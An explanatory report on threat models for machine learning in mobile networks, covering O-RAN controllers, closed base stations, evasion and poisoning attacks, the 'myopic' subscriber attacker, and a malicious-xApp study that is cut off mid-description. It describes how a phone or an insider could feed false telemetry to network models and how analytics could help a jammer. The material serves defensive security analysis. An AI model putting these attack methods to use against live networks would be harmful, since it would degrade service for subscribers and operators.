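# Adversarial machine learning threat models for constrained telecommunication networks

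## How is machine learning used in a mobile network, and what is a threat model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Researchers developed the early attacks on spam filters and later on image classifiers, showing that a small, deliberate change to an input could make a trained model give a wrong answer (NIST, 2025). Mobile operators have begun to use similar models to choose radio settings, spread traffic over the network and switch equipment off in quiet hours. Most published attacks assume an adversary who can send a model any input and read its output, but a mobile network seldom gives anyone that much access. How far the known attacks carry over depends on what data a model reads, who can access those data on the way, and how long the equipment has to act, all of which vary across the network.

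### From the phone to the core network

A phone connects by radio to a base station, which serves one or more areas called cells. The standard term for the phone is "user equipment", since the device may also be a car or a sensor. The base stations connect to the core network, which checks subscriptions, handles billing and passes traffic to and from the internet. The base stations and the controllers that manage them form the radio access network (RAN), where most of the machine learning models discussed here run.

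For a long time, one manufacturer supplied the whole base station. The radio unit near the antenna and the baseband unit that processes its signals communicated over the manufacturer's own protocol, which tied the operator to that manufacturer (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026, *ML-Enabled Open RAN*). In a closed base station, the models, data and decisions all stay inside one vendor's trusted equipment. Open RAN (O-RAN) splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, with standard interfaces between them. It also adds a RAN controller (RIC), a platform on which the operator can run other firms' software.

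Suppose the phone is on a moving train. At short intervals it measures the signal strength of its own cell and neighbouring ones and reports the results. It also computes a channel quality indicator, a single number for how good the reception is, which the base station uses to pick a transmission rate. As the train moves, one cell's signal fades and another's grows. Once the gap between the reported strengths passes a threshold, the base station orders a handover, the transfer of the connection from one cell to another. The base station cannot measure reception at the phone's end of the link, so it relies on numbers from the subscriber's own device for both decisions.

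The base station also measures throughput, lost packets, the share of radio capacity in use, and traffic patterns. The network's telemetry consists of all the performance measurements that devices and base stations report, which the models use as input.

### Where the models sit, and how long they have

Models used on the radio link face the tightest deadlines. A 5G base station allocates its capacity in slots of a millisecond or less, and a model that helps set up the next transmission has to finish within that time. Learned models suit several tasks there. A base station with many antennas needs channel state information, which describes how the channel distorts the signal from each antenna. In systems that send and receive on different frequencies, the phone has to measure this and send it back. The report uses uplink capacity and is already becoming outdated when it arrives. A neural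 network on the phone can compress the report for a matching network at the base station to restore. A model can also use past measurements to predict the channel state at the moment when the base station will need it. At high frequencies, the base station also has to aim a narrow beam at each device, and a model can predict the best beam from measurements of a few others or from the beams that worked a moment ago.

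Some of these uses are now in the standards for mobile networks, which a body called 3GPP issues in numbered releases. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* that Release 19 moved channel prediction, both kinds of beam prediction and learned positioning into binding specifications. All of these are one-sided, meaning that they use a single model, on the phone or in the network. Compression needs two models that fit each other, often from two vendors, and Release 19 left it under study. According to *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025), Release 20 is to specify a restricted form of it that compresses over space and frequency but not over time. Deployment also comes some time after specification. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) puts the end of the core Release 19 work in 2025, with conformance work for devices running through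 2026.

Models that run entirely inside one vendor's base station need no standard, and their development has moved faster. In June 2026, Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) announced a software subscription that puts models into existing basebands and radios, with inference times in microseconds. One feature is link adaptation, which chooses the transmission rate from predicted radio conditions. Ericsson (2026) had reported a month earlier that this feature was in large-scale commercial trials on live T-Mobile traffic, and in August it described a trial on SoftBank's commercial network in Japan (Ericsson, 2026). The company's claim of "more than 15 deployments and trials" does not separate the two, and its performance figures, such as up to 20 percent more downlink throughput, are self-reported. Still, learned link adaptation is on sale and has carried real subscribers' traffic, which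 was not true when most of the security research on this subject began.

Models also help to run the RAN as a whole. *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis written with Nokia, explains two of the uses that 3GPP proposed. In energy saving, a model forecasts the traffic in a cell. If the forecast falls below a threshold, the network moves the remaining users to a neighbouring cell and switches the empty one off. In load balancing, a model forecasts which cells will fill up, and the network steers users away from them in advance. Both uses involve handover, the transfer of a user's connection from one cell to another. Mistakes can spread between cells, because users moved out of a crowded cell may overload the one that receives them.

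3GPP describes a machine learning feature as a loop of four functions. Data collection gathers measurements and passes them on unprocessed. Model training uses them to fit the model and periodically refit it. Model inference turns new measurements into a prediction or a decision. An actor carries out the decision and sends back feedback, which may become training data. All four functions can run in one base station or be spread across several pieces of equipment. The loop matters for security because an attacker who can alter the data being collected may affect both the next decision and the next version of the model. Retraining is also hard to avoid. Gao and colleagues trained channel-report models on data from one radio simulator and tested them on data from another. Performance fell sharply, and fine-tuning on the new data recovered most of the loss.

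It is hard to say how many live cells already use machine learning for energy saving or load balancing. In November 2024, Kumar wrote that many features were being planned and a few were in development or trials. Ericsson says its products have had "AI functionality" since 4G, but that term is broad enough to include features that don't use machine learning.

O-RAN gives the same kinds of task to separate applications, with explicit time limits. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the controller. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, which work on timescales longer than a second. It also manages model training and updates and sends policy guidance to the faster controller. The paper's test cases are an xApp that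 detects radio interference, run on an over-the-air testbed, and an rApp that saves power, run on a commercial emulator.

The best recent indication of rApp use in live networks is second-hand. TelecomLead's *MWC 2026* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which found that many vendors claim to offer rApps but only a few have shown production-level deployments with standard-compliant interfaces. Ericsson is one of those few, so the same company can supply both closed equipment and open applications. An operator may well have both, with an rApp setting policy for base stations whose internal models only the vendor can see.

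### What a threat model states

A threat model describes the goal, knowledge, capabilities and point of access of the attacker a system is judged against. Without one, the claim that a machine learning model is secure has no definite meaning, because a load-balancing model may withstand a subscriber with a modified phone but fail immediately against a technician who can edit its database.

NIST classifies attackers' goals as denying others the use of the system (availability), making it produce wrong outputs (integrity), or extracting information from it (privacy). In a network, an integrity violation can also become an availability violation. If an attacker makes a model wrongly forecast that a cell will be empty, and the network then switches the cell off, its users lose service.

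The same taxonomy lists the capabilities an attacker may have. She may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at decision time or the source code, or she may have query access, which lets her submit inputs and receive predictions. Another entry covers whether she can also set the labels on training samples. Kumar adapts the list to base stations and adds passive query access as the one substantive change. An intruder in a base station may be unable to submit inputs to the model, but she can collect much the same information if she can observe its inputs and outputs.

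A threat model for a network should list the attacker's point of access separately, because it determines most of the other entries. Kumar distinguishes an actor outside the RAN, who can influence measurements only before they reach data collection, from one inside, who can alter data on their way to the model and see the model's output. In the threat model of Gajjar and colleagues, the attacker gains access to the controller's shared data, for example through a malicious application, and can read and change the telemetry that another application's model is about to use. In *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022), the attacker has only an ordinary subscription. The paper calls her myopic because she controls only her own devices and sees neither the model nor its output. Both attackers try to degrade the network's performance by changing what a model reads, but their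 access differs so much that the results of one study are little evidence of the danger from the other attacker.

Knowledge has a vocabulary of its own, in which the model is a box that the attacker can or cannot see into.

| Attacker | What she knows | Can she obtain the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model, its parameters and the features it reads; often the training data too | Yes, she can compute them herself |
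| Grey-box | Part of this, for example the architecture but not the parameters | Depends on the case |
| Black-box | Nothing, or very little, about the inner workings | Usually, by querying the model |
| No-box | The training data, but not the model | No |

White-box attacks are seldom realistic, but NIST explains that they are studied to test a system against the worst case. Definitions of "black-box" vary. Apruzzese and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can query the model, and "no-box" for one who cannot interact with it at all. NIST defines a black-box attacker more loosely, as one who has minimal knowledge and "might" have query access. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether an attacker ever sees the model's outputs or how deep inside the network she is. For example, Gajjar and colleagues rightly call their attack black-box because the attacker knows nothing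 about the model's design, but she has a position in the network that no subscriber has.

### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input at decision time so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Write x for the signals or traffic that a device sends, F(x) for the features, the numbers that the network computes from them, and M for the model. An attacker who can edit the features directly looks for a perturbation δ such that

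M(F(x) + δ) ≠ M(F(x)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε the budget that keeps it small. An attacker who can change only what the device sends has to find

M(F(x + δ)) ≠ M(F(x)).

Apart from the symbols and the explicit budget, this formulation comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who call the two cases feature space and problem space. In both cases, the correct output must stay the same. If a phone moves to the edge of a cell and reports a weak signal, the model's output changes, but so does the correct output, so this is not an attack. Many network models return a quantity, such as next hour's load, so even the smallest change satisfies the inequality. For these models, it makes more sense to require the output to change by more than a margin τ, written |M(F(x + δ)) − M(F(x))| > τ, with τ large enough to alter what the network does. In a network, an attacker could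 alter an interference detector's telemetry so that it reports a clean channel, which would leave the base station with settings that no longer suit the conditions.

Poisoning means altering training data or a stored model so that the model behaves wrongly later. If a group of devices produced misleading traffic in one cell for weeks, an energy-saving model that the operator retrains on data from that period might learn to expect quiet evenings there and switch the cell off when people need it. A backdoor is a type of poisoning in which the model works normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker planted.

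In model extraction, the attacker tries to learn a model's parameters or just to train a copy that imitates it, called a surrogate model. The surrogate is usually a means to another attack, because the attacker can take time to develop an evasion attack on it and then use that attack on the original. Gajjar and colleagues train a surrogate in O-RAN on recorded pairs of the victim application's inputs and decisions.

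Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a handover model was trained on the movements of real subscribers, confirming that one person's trace was in the data would show that the person was in the region when the operator collected it. The attacker needs some view of the model's outputs, so the threat comes far more from people with access to the equipment or the controller than from other subscribers.

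## Which assumptions of the standard threat models fail at a closed base station?

Most published attacks draw on the same few assumptions about the attacker: that she can submit any input, repeat the attempt, see the model's label or confidence score, know its features, and take as long as she needs. They also assume that she must keep her change to the input small. A subscriber who uses a modified phone to attack a closed base station's model from within range lacks most of the first five advantages, but the base station does not limit the size of her change. The table compares her with an intruder who can already read and edit data inside the base station.

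| Assumption | Methods that need it | Subscriber with a phone | Intruder inside the base station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any input | Evasion by direct search over the features | Only what her device can send | Yes, by editing collected data |
| Repeated queries | Score-based and decision-based evasion, most model extraction | She can repeat inputs but gets no matching answers | Passive: she watches inputs and outputs |
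| Labels or scores | The same methods, and membership inference | No, apart from some effects on her own phone | Yes |
| Known features | White-box and grey-box evasion, transfer from a surrogate | Some, from standards and papers | Most or all |
| Small change | A limit in most image attacks and in certified defences | Does not bind her | Does not bind her |
| Unlimited time | A fresh search for every input | Mainly for preparation | Mainly for preparation |

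### What she can send, and how much she can change

In the classic evasion method, as Kumar describes it, the attacker starts from one sample and searches within a maximum distance for the version that the classifier misclassifies with the greatest confidence. The attacker must be able to set each feature to any value within that limit. At a closed base station, only an intruder who edits measurements after the equipment has collected them can do that, and Kumar assigns the method only to insiders.

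A subscriber chooses what her phone sends, and the network computes the model's features from it. Apruzzese and colleagues set three conditions for a simulated attack to represent something a phone could really do. The change must be within the attacker's capabilities, keep dependent values consistent with one another, and respect the limits of the process that produces the data. A TCP packet, for example, carries a payload of 0 to 1,500 bytes. The network's own processing would reject an input that broke these rules before it reached the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, arguing that their features are so closely correlated and constrained that changing each one freely is hardly feasible in practice.

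In image recognition, a small budget ε limits the size of the attacker's change, as a proxy for the requirement that a person looking at the picture should notice nothing odd. No one looks at a phone's signal reports in that way. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker weighs the resources an attack needs against its benefit and does not look for the smallest change that works. The attacker's limits are the values that the protocol allows, the effort of producing them and the risk that some check will flag them. A phone can report the worst possible channel quality as easily as a value slightly below the true one. A false report does not change the real reception, however large the error, so the correct output stays the same.

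Dropping the budget weakens some defences. A certified defence guarantees that a model's output will hold only for changes up to size ε, so Apruzzese and colleagues left such defences out of their experiments. In one experiment, they also limited the phone to one false report a minute, because they thought continuous false reports could hardly count as an adversarial example. That limit is reasonable for a study of machine learning, but an operator has no reason to care whether an attack on its network meets the definition.

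### What comes back

Two families of evasion attack require only the model's outputs, not knowledge of its design. In a score-based attack, the attacker adjusts her input to lower the model's confidence. Some versions use many queries to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most. A decision-based attack needs only the final label. The attacker starts with a large change that produces a wrong label and shrinks it step by step, checking each time that the label is still wrong.

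Kumar excludes data reconstruction and membership inference as threats to a model inside a physical base station, arguing that an outsider cannot get the access they require. Data reconstruction needs active queries, and membership inference needs direct output from the model. He also rules out membership inference by insiders because they already have the data.

A phone sends measurement reports to the base station all day, and each one is an input. However, an attacker cannot use these reports to guide a search for adversarial inputs, because the base station does not return a prediction that she can match to a particular report. She also cannot keep other conditions fixed between attempts, since other users come and go and the radio channel changes as people and vehicles move.

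Such isolation also occurs outside telecommunications. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 48.1 percent said that outsiders could not query their model, and 39.5 percent said that they could. Where queries were possible, respondents tended to allow either very few or any number, with about 16 percent allowing fewer than 100 and about as many setting no limit. Of the eleven papers on black-box evasion that the survey used for comparison, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8 percent of respondents reported.

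A smaller group, 7.4 percent, let outsiders submit inputs but showed them no outputs, which is close to a subscriber's position at a base station. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous" with the attacker. Their respondents came from many industries and answered for one project each, so the percentages do not show how common closed models are in mobile networks. They do suggest that the mismatch extends beyond this industry.

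### What she knows, and how long she has

An attacker who cannot query the target may still train a surrogate on other data and hope that attacks on it also work on the target. Kumar notes that an input that fools one model will often fool another trained for the same task, even if the algorithm and training data differ. The attacker still needs to know what kind of data the target uses, but for many network models she can guess this from standards and research papers. For example, someone who knows that base stations predict channel quality can expect the model's inputs to include signal strength and perhaps counts of packets and bytes.

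An attacker can't learn from published papers how the operator prepares the model's inputs. In one of the cases that Apruzzese and colleagues study, the inputs are summaries of traffic. Different tools produce different summaries from the same packets, and the operator keeps its choice of tool confidential. An attacker who used the wrong tool would train a surrogate on different numbers from those the real model receives. Gao and colleagues found that models lost accuracy when moved between simulators, so a surrogate trained on public simulations may also resemble the real model less than the attacker hopes. This is an inference, however, because their experiment did not test whether the accuracy losses carry over to attacks.

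An attacker also has less time at a base station than elsewhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a search that computes, at each step, which positions in the input to change and to what, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. Trying more candidates per step raised the success rate only up to a point, while the amount of computation kept growing. Someone attacking a malware detector can run this search offline, because the file does not change in the meantime. A model that helps set up a radio transmission uses its input within about a millisecond, so any search that begins when the input appears will finish too late.

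The argument about time limits is weaker for slower models. A model that forecasts the next hour's traffic leaves an attacker plenty of time to compute, so the attacker's inability to see the model's outputs protects the network more than the time limit does. Even under a short deadline, an attacker with a good enough surrogate model can compute a universal perturbation in advance and apply it without further calculation.

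Atli argued in 2026 that attackers outside the base station can neither query its models nor run iterative attacks on them. The small models suited to a base station may be less robust than larger ones, Atli conceded, but they are also harder to reach. An operator would then rely less on the model's robustness and more on the security of the building, software and staff around it. This may be a good trade for protecting the model's parameters and outputs, but its inputs are more exposed because many of them come from subscribers' phones.

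### The myopic attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues turned this subscriber into a formal threat model. Let F be the set of all features that the model reads. The attacker knows a subset K of them, and within K there is a subset C that she can change on purpose:

C ⊆ K ⊆ F.

Her actions may also change features she did not intend to change. Let A be the set of features that actually change. A contains C but can extend beyond K to features she doesn't know exist.

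In one of their cases, all four sets differ. The model helps with network slicing, which divides a network's capacity into portions for different kinds of service. It uses summaries of connections to classify each one as active, such as a person browsing the web, or passive, such as an automatic check for updates. The attacker can infer that the summaries contain addresses, ports, duration, packets and bytes, which make up K. The network assigns her address and the service provider sets the port, so C contains only packets and bytes, which she can increase by sending more packets or padding them with junk. When the researchers did this to recorded traffic and recomputed the summaries, the durations also changed. The model also used separate byte counts for each direction, which she did not know, and some of the extra packets ended up in the summaries of other connections.

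In another case, a published slicing model chooses the slice from indicators such as the permitted packet delay and the time of day. The attacker can learn every feature from the paper, so K equals F. But only the network can set most of these values, so C contains only the hour and the day. None of her attempts fooled the model. An operator can therefore reduce its exposure by choosing features that subscribers do not supply, even if the list of features is public.

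The attacker's goal is to damage the companies that run the network. She controls her device completely, from how she uses an app down to the operating system and hardware, but she cannot alter data once the network has acquired it. She knows nothing about the training data, so she guesses a change in problem space and hopes it affects the model.

The attacker has to guess the model's prediction because two layers hide it from her. The model M produces M(F(x)), and a network function N combines this with other input I, such as the behaviour of other users or the state of the network, so the function's decision, N(M(F(x)), I), mixes her influence with everyone else's. She does not see that decision either, only the response of the whole network, which depends on all the devices connected to it.

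The comparison with the "box" models that Apruzzese and colleagues draw up comes down to three properties.

| Attacker | Knowledge available | Can she optimise her change? | Does she see the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model and all its features | Yes | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some of the features | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box | None | Yes | Yes |
| No-box | All the features and the training data | Yes | No |
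| Myopic | Some of the features | No | No |

The no-box attacker cannot see predictions either, but she can train a close copy of the model from the data and optimise against that. For the myopic attacker in the last row, the "box" is the entire network, whereas in the older threat models it is the machine learning component, and the attacker is directly outside it.

Apruzzese and colleagues give two reasons why guessing may still be worthwhile for an attacker. First, an ordinary subscription is enough to connect a device, so she can bring many phones into a cell and make many guesses at little cost. Once she has learned to bypass the protections on one phone, she can do the same on others of the same brand. Second, operators sign agreements that penalize them for missing a promised quality of service, so even a modest loss of quality might cost them money. The researchers did not estimate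 how much. They tested six prototypes from research papers and found five vulnerable. Several operators told them that the threat was real, though the paper doesn't give their names or number.

The definition may also slightly understate what the attacker can observe. Kumar notes that an outsider could still infer something if a model's output changed the configuration of her own phone, and some models cause such changes routinely. A base station has to tell a phone which transmission rate it has chosen so that the phone can decode the signal, and it sends the phone an order before a handover. A subscriber who falsifies her channel reports can therefore see what rate she gets. She sees it only for her own connection and only after other rules have acted on the prediction, but she can collect many observations. Neither study measured how much she could learn this way. The assumption that the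 model gives no feedback is better treated as an approximation for link adaptation, but it seems close to true for forecasts of a cell's traffic.

Kumar's framework has the opposite fault of making the outsider too weak. He recognises that an outsider can alter measurements before the base station collects them, but treats this only as a way to influence training data. He attributes control over inputs at decision time to insiders, although 3GPP's loop uses the same collected data for both training and decisions. A security review that followed his table strictly would therefore list no evasion attack by an ordinary subscriber. The myopic attacker model is meant to cover that case.

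### Should the defender assume the worst?

Although an operator has some reason to ignore white-box attacks when a base station grants so little access, there is a serious case for planning for them as well as for the myopic attacker, because the model can leak. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the whole system except the key, because designs leak and keys are easy to replace. A neural network has no key to replace, so if its parameters leak, the vendor has to train a different model. Even that may not help much, because attacks often transfer between models that do the same job.

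The industry doesn't rely on perfect isolation either. Ericsson's *Securing an open AI driven mobile network* lists model theft and supply chain attacks among the threats to learned components, and adds that such attacks are hard to detect because models keep changing as they train on new data. Telecompetitor quotes a paper by AT&T and Ericsson on machine learning in mobile networks: "Assume the adversary is in the network." An insider with passive query access could also take a surrogate model off site and work on it there.

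A vendor that sells a model as a software feature may install the same version at many sites. An attacker who extracted it from one unit would have white-box knowledge of every copy, and could use a prepared attack against a base station that nobody had broken into. Local retraining would make the copies diverge, but how much is hard to predict.

The worst-case side also has a mathematical argument. Let Δ be the set of changes that an attacker can produce, and H(δ) the harm that a change δ does. Her knowledge affects which change she picks, but not what a given change does to the network. So for any δ in Δ, however she found it,

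H(δ) ≤ max { H(δ′) : δ′ ∈ Δ }.

A defender who owns the model can search for the maximum on the right with every advantage the real attacker lacks. If the worst result is tolerable, the defender doesn't need to predict who will attack or what they will know. The bound also covers attack methods no one has invented yet, provided they use changes in Δ. This matters for equipment that stays in service for years.

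In practice the bound is less solid than the formula suggests, because a test reports only the worst change its search found, which may be well below the maximum. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that some defences make standard gradient-based searches fail without removing the weakness. New search techniques circumvented seven of the nine defences in its case study. This shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. It does not show that a locked cabinet is useless, because the attackers had access to the models.

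The choice of Δ matters at least as much. Most white-box tests limit the change to a small ε, but a myopic attacker is not bound by that limit. A model that passes a white-box test with a small budget may still fail when a phone reports the lowest signal quality that the protocol allows. In that case, the test does not give an upper bound on what a subscriber can do.

The most direct reply concerns money and accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models at all, and they offer a simple calculation. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, and a share p of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. A robust model resists attacks but gives up z in accuracy. If an ordinary error costs c and a successful attack costs c′, the two models do equally well when

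c(1 − p)(1 − A) + c′p = c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c′p(1 − A + z).

With equal costs this reduces to z = Ap. If a model is 95 percent accurate and faces attacks in 1 percent of its predictions, the robust version must keep at least 94.05 percent accuracy to be worth using, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. This calculation leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. They prefer to put resources into the system around the model.

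The conclusion depends heavily on how much more harm a successful attack does than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the same equation allows a loss of about 8.7 points. At that ratio, if attacks are a hundred times rarer, the allowance falls to roughly a tenth of a point. Base station features differ widely in both the relative harm and the frequency of attacks. For example, a wrong transmission rate on an attacker's own link mostly harms the attacker, while a wrong forecast that switches off a cell harms everyone in it. The formula also takes p as fixed, but a leak of a widely installed model could raise it at many sites at once, so the answer to the worst-case argument holds only until such a leak.

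Evidence about real attackers supports the realistic side, within limits. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper with three case studies from practice, reports that people who attack learned systems mostly use simple tactics, and asks researchers to state precisely what an attack costs. *A No-Defense Defense* calls blind changes, made with no knowledge of the model and no queries, the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors. That claim calls for some caution because it supports the paper's case for doing without a special defence. Simple tactics may also dominate because they still work. An attacker without gradients is not necessarily weak. The malware study supposes that she could replace the gradient with random trials and keep the best, but she would need a model that responds to her trials, which an outsider at a closed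 base station does not have.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about priorities and the other about testing. The realistic side is right that the success rate in a white-box paper is a poor measure of the risk from subscribers, and that giving up accuracy on every model in a base station to resist such an attack would be a mistake. But the worst-case side is right about testing, which takes far fewer resources than making a model robust and doesn't affect the deployed model's accuracy. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves grant that white-box and black-box attacks do more damage than myopic ones, and want operators to consider both.

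The most useful test would assume that the attacker knows everything but can change only what a phone can send. A leak could expose the system's details overnight, but it would not enlarge the set C, which depends on the protocol and the vendor's choice of features. The test would search for the worst change within the protocol's limits, without an artificial ε, and give a bound that applies to subscribers now and after a breach. It would not cover an intruder who edits the data directly. It also requires the real model and processing chain. Operators told Apruzzese and colleagues that non-disclosure agreements covered all such equipment at the time, so only the vendor, or someone the vendor admits, can run the test on a closed base station.

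## How isolated is the equipment, and who can get past the isolation?

An intruder who can read and edit data inside a base station has most of the advantages that a subscriber lacks. How much an operator should worry about such an intruder depends on how hard that access is to get. Public standards set a minimum level of protection for closed equipment, and the vendor and operator decide the rest. O-RAN needs further rules because its applications come from several firms and share their data.

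### The trust boundary of a closed base station

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that accept each other's data without checking it from everything whose messages they must check first. For a 5G base station, the reference is the chapter *Security requirements and features* in 3GPP's Release 18 specification, which ETSI published in Europe as *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* (2024).

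Every base station connects to the operator's operations and maintenance system, which sets its parameters and sends it software. The station must authenticate that system and check that it is authorised to make a change, so that attackers cannot alter settings or software "via local or remote access". The connection needs encryption, integrity protection (to detect altered messages) and replay protection (to stop attackers from resending old ones). The station must also verify software updates before installing them, and it may use only authorised software and data. 3GPP recommends a mechanism for giving each base station a digital certificate that proves its identity, but lets operators decide whether to use it.

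Any part of the base station that handles keys, subscribers' traffic or signalling in readable form needs protection from physical attack. Where a part lacks it, the whole unit belongs in a physically secure location and the readable material in a "secure environment". This is a logical part of the base station that stores long-term secrets and vital configuration data, runs encryption and the sensitive steps of starting up, and admits only authorised access. A model that runs on the ordinary baseband processor is inside the cabinet but not necessarily inside the secure environment. An attacker who gains administrator rights on that processor may therefore be able to read the model's parameters, even without access to the keys.

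On the radio side, the phone and the network authenticate each other and derive shared keys. The phone sends its measurement reports in control messages that must be integrity protected, apart from some listed exceptions and emergency calls without authentication. Encrypting these messages is optional. The integrity protection prevents a bystander from altering another subscriber's measurement report unnoticed. However, a subscriber can modify her own phone to report a false signal strength, and the report will still carry a valid integrity check because her phone computes it. The channel quality indicator has less protection, since it travels in a lower protocol layer for which the chapter sets no integrity requirement.

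### Gaps in the boundary

3GPP's Release 18 requirements for the base station do not mention machine learning models, as learned channel prediction became a binding feature only in the next release. Vendors are left to decide which rules apply to a model. If a vendor ships the model inside a software release, the model gets the same checks as the rest of the release. If the station loads the model's parameters from a separate file, the general rule that it must use authorised data still applies, but the requirement to verify updates before installation covers only software. A model that the station retrains on local data is harder to protect, because the vendor cannot sign parameters created after the equipment leaves the factory. The station would have to sign them itself, with a key from its secure environment.

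Configuration files raise the same problem. An intruder who raises the threshold below which an energy-saving feature switches a cell off gets the same result as one who manipulates the forecast, with much less work. The secure environment must be able to store "vital configuration data", but the vendor decides which settings are vital.

Some people have legitimate access to the equipment. Kumar classifies potential attackers from the operator's point of view, so only the operator's own employees count as insiders. The manufacturer's feature developers and its troubleshooting and maintenance staff count as external, although the developers know the model best and maintenance staff need access to the equipment to do their work. The thesis assumes that no unauthorised person can reach the base station or its data channels. This is a sensible way to study the machine learning threats separately,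 but it does not cover people who are authorised. A maintenance engineer with valid credentials passes every check in the 3GPP chapter, as does anyone who steals those credentials. Kumar also lists outside software libraries such as TensorFlow among the assets that need protection, because a flaw in one of them would reach the base station inside a correctly signed update.

A model's data can also come from outside the boundary. A load-balancing model may use feedback from phones, measurements from other network nodes and historical records. The base station can confirm which neighbour sent a load report, but it cannot directly check that neighbour's load. An attacker who controls a poorly protected node could therefore influence decisions in a well-protected one.

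Small indoor base stations are the hardest to protect physically. In *Oh No, My RAN! Breaking Into an O-RAN 5G Indoor Base Station*, Janzen, Becker and colleagues (2024) call them a prime target because they are difficult to secure against physical access and highly connected within the RAN. The team studied an O-RAN unit, so their findings are not evidence about the software in closed units. But a closed unit on an office ceiling is no harder to reach, and an operator could not credibly call the office a physically secure location.

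### How O-RAN replaces isolation with permissions

In O-RAN, applications read telemetry from a shared database on the controller. An xApp reaches this database through the shared data layer, a programming interface for reading, writing and modifying entries. Applications on the controller routinely use this interface because several of them need the same measurements, whereas a closed base station does not need to offer one to outsiders.

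The O-RAN Alliance issues the architecture's specifications, so it controls who may install an application and what that application may access. Gajjar and colleagues describe the rules. A supplier submits an xApp to the operator with a description and credentials. The platform checks the package cryptographically for tampering. Each xApp has an identifier tied to its credentials and a certificate signed by the operator. It uses the certificate to set up encrypted connections in which both sides prove their identity. The controller must authenticate the xApp before granting it access to the shared data layer.

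Permissions then limit what the application can do. Role-based access control grants rights according to the application's role, and attribute-based access control can refine them by function or operating context. For instance, an interference detector could be allowed to read signal measurements but not change them. The rules for rApps are similar, except that the service management platform authenticates them.

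These controls establish where an application came from, but not what it will do. Gajjar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which signed xApps used unguarded functions of the interface to the base stations to extract data or manipulate scheduling. They also cite a security review in which the NTIA, a US government agency, acknowledges that dormant code, outdated libraries and hidden backdoors often escape detection when an operator admits an application. Most controllers do not monitor an application's behaviour afterwards. Operators may end up obtaining xApps and rApps from marketplaces similar to phone app stores, where malicious apps reach many users despite vetting.

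The permissions can also be too broad. An operator might grant an application write access to telemetry when it only needs to read it, and nobody may notice because the application works. Careful configuration would remove that risk, but an rApp that cleans and aggregates measurements for other applications needs write access. If its supplier is malicious or compromised, the rApp can alter the figures those applications read without breaking any access rule.

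Isolation between applications is imperfect in other ways. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) summarises a list of threats from the O-RAN Alliance's security working group. One xApp can use so much of the platform's shared computing resources that the others run short. It can also deny service by deliberately making radio decisions that conflict with those of the base station or another xApp. Unauthorised access to the controller's database could expose data about individual subscribers. None of these attacks involves fooling a model, so hardening the models would not prevent them.

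Some weaknesses are in the controller's own software. Gajjar and colleagues report that an audit of the O-RAN Software Community's open-source controller found hardcoded passwords, unvalidated inputs and insecure default settings. Commercial controllers may have fixed such flaws or may have others.

O-RAN also has interfaces that exchange data with other organisations. The near-real-time controller supplies network analytics to authorised outside customers through an interface called Y1. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which a properly authenticated customer passed these analytics to a jammer. The jammer transmitted only when it would do harm, and had much the same effect as one that was always on while using far less energy. The customer did not need write access or attack any model. Another interface, A1, can bring outside data into the controllers, which gives a dishonest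 data provider a way to influence them.

Anyone can install the open-source O-RAN controller and look for flaws, whereas few outsiders have been able to examine a closed base station, so O-RAN's longer list of known weaknesses does not prove that it is less secure. The clearer difference is in how many parties an operator has to trust. An operator with closed equipment has to trust one vendor and its staff, while an operator with an open controller also has to trust every supplier whose application can write to the shared data.

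### A malicious application on the controller

Chiejina and colleagues tested what a malicious xApp could do to another xApp. They built a small LTE/5G laboratory network with one phone, one base station, a controller and an over-the-air jammer. The targeted xApp detects interference on the link from the phone to the base station. The network adapted its transmission rate to the conditions when this xApp detected interference, and otherwise used the highest available rate.

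The victim has two versions. The first reads spectrograms, which are 128-by-128-pixel pictures of the radio signal, and its neural network has 163,922 parameters. Its training set was 10,000 spectrograms, half of them with interference. The second reads four performance measurements (signal quality, bit rate, error rate and transmission rate setting) over 15 successive time windows and has 6,546 parameters. The second version is closer to standard O-RAN. Under the O-RAN Alliance's preferred division of the base station, the radio unit does the low-level signal processing, so the controller receives measurements but not the raw signal that a spectrogram requires.

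The malicious xApp altered records in the shared database before the victim read them, so that the victim would report a clean channel while the jammer was on. In the study, the attacker had full knowledge of the model and write access to the database. The attacker used the model's gradient to find the change, in either one step or five smaller ones, and could change each input value by at most ε.

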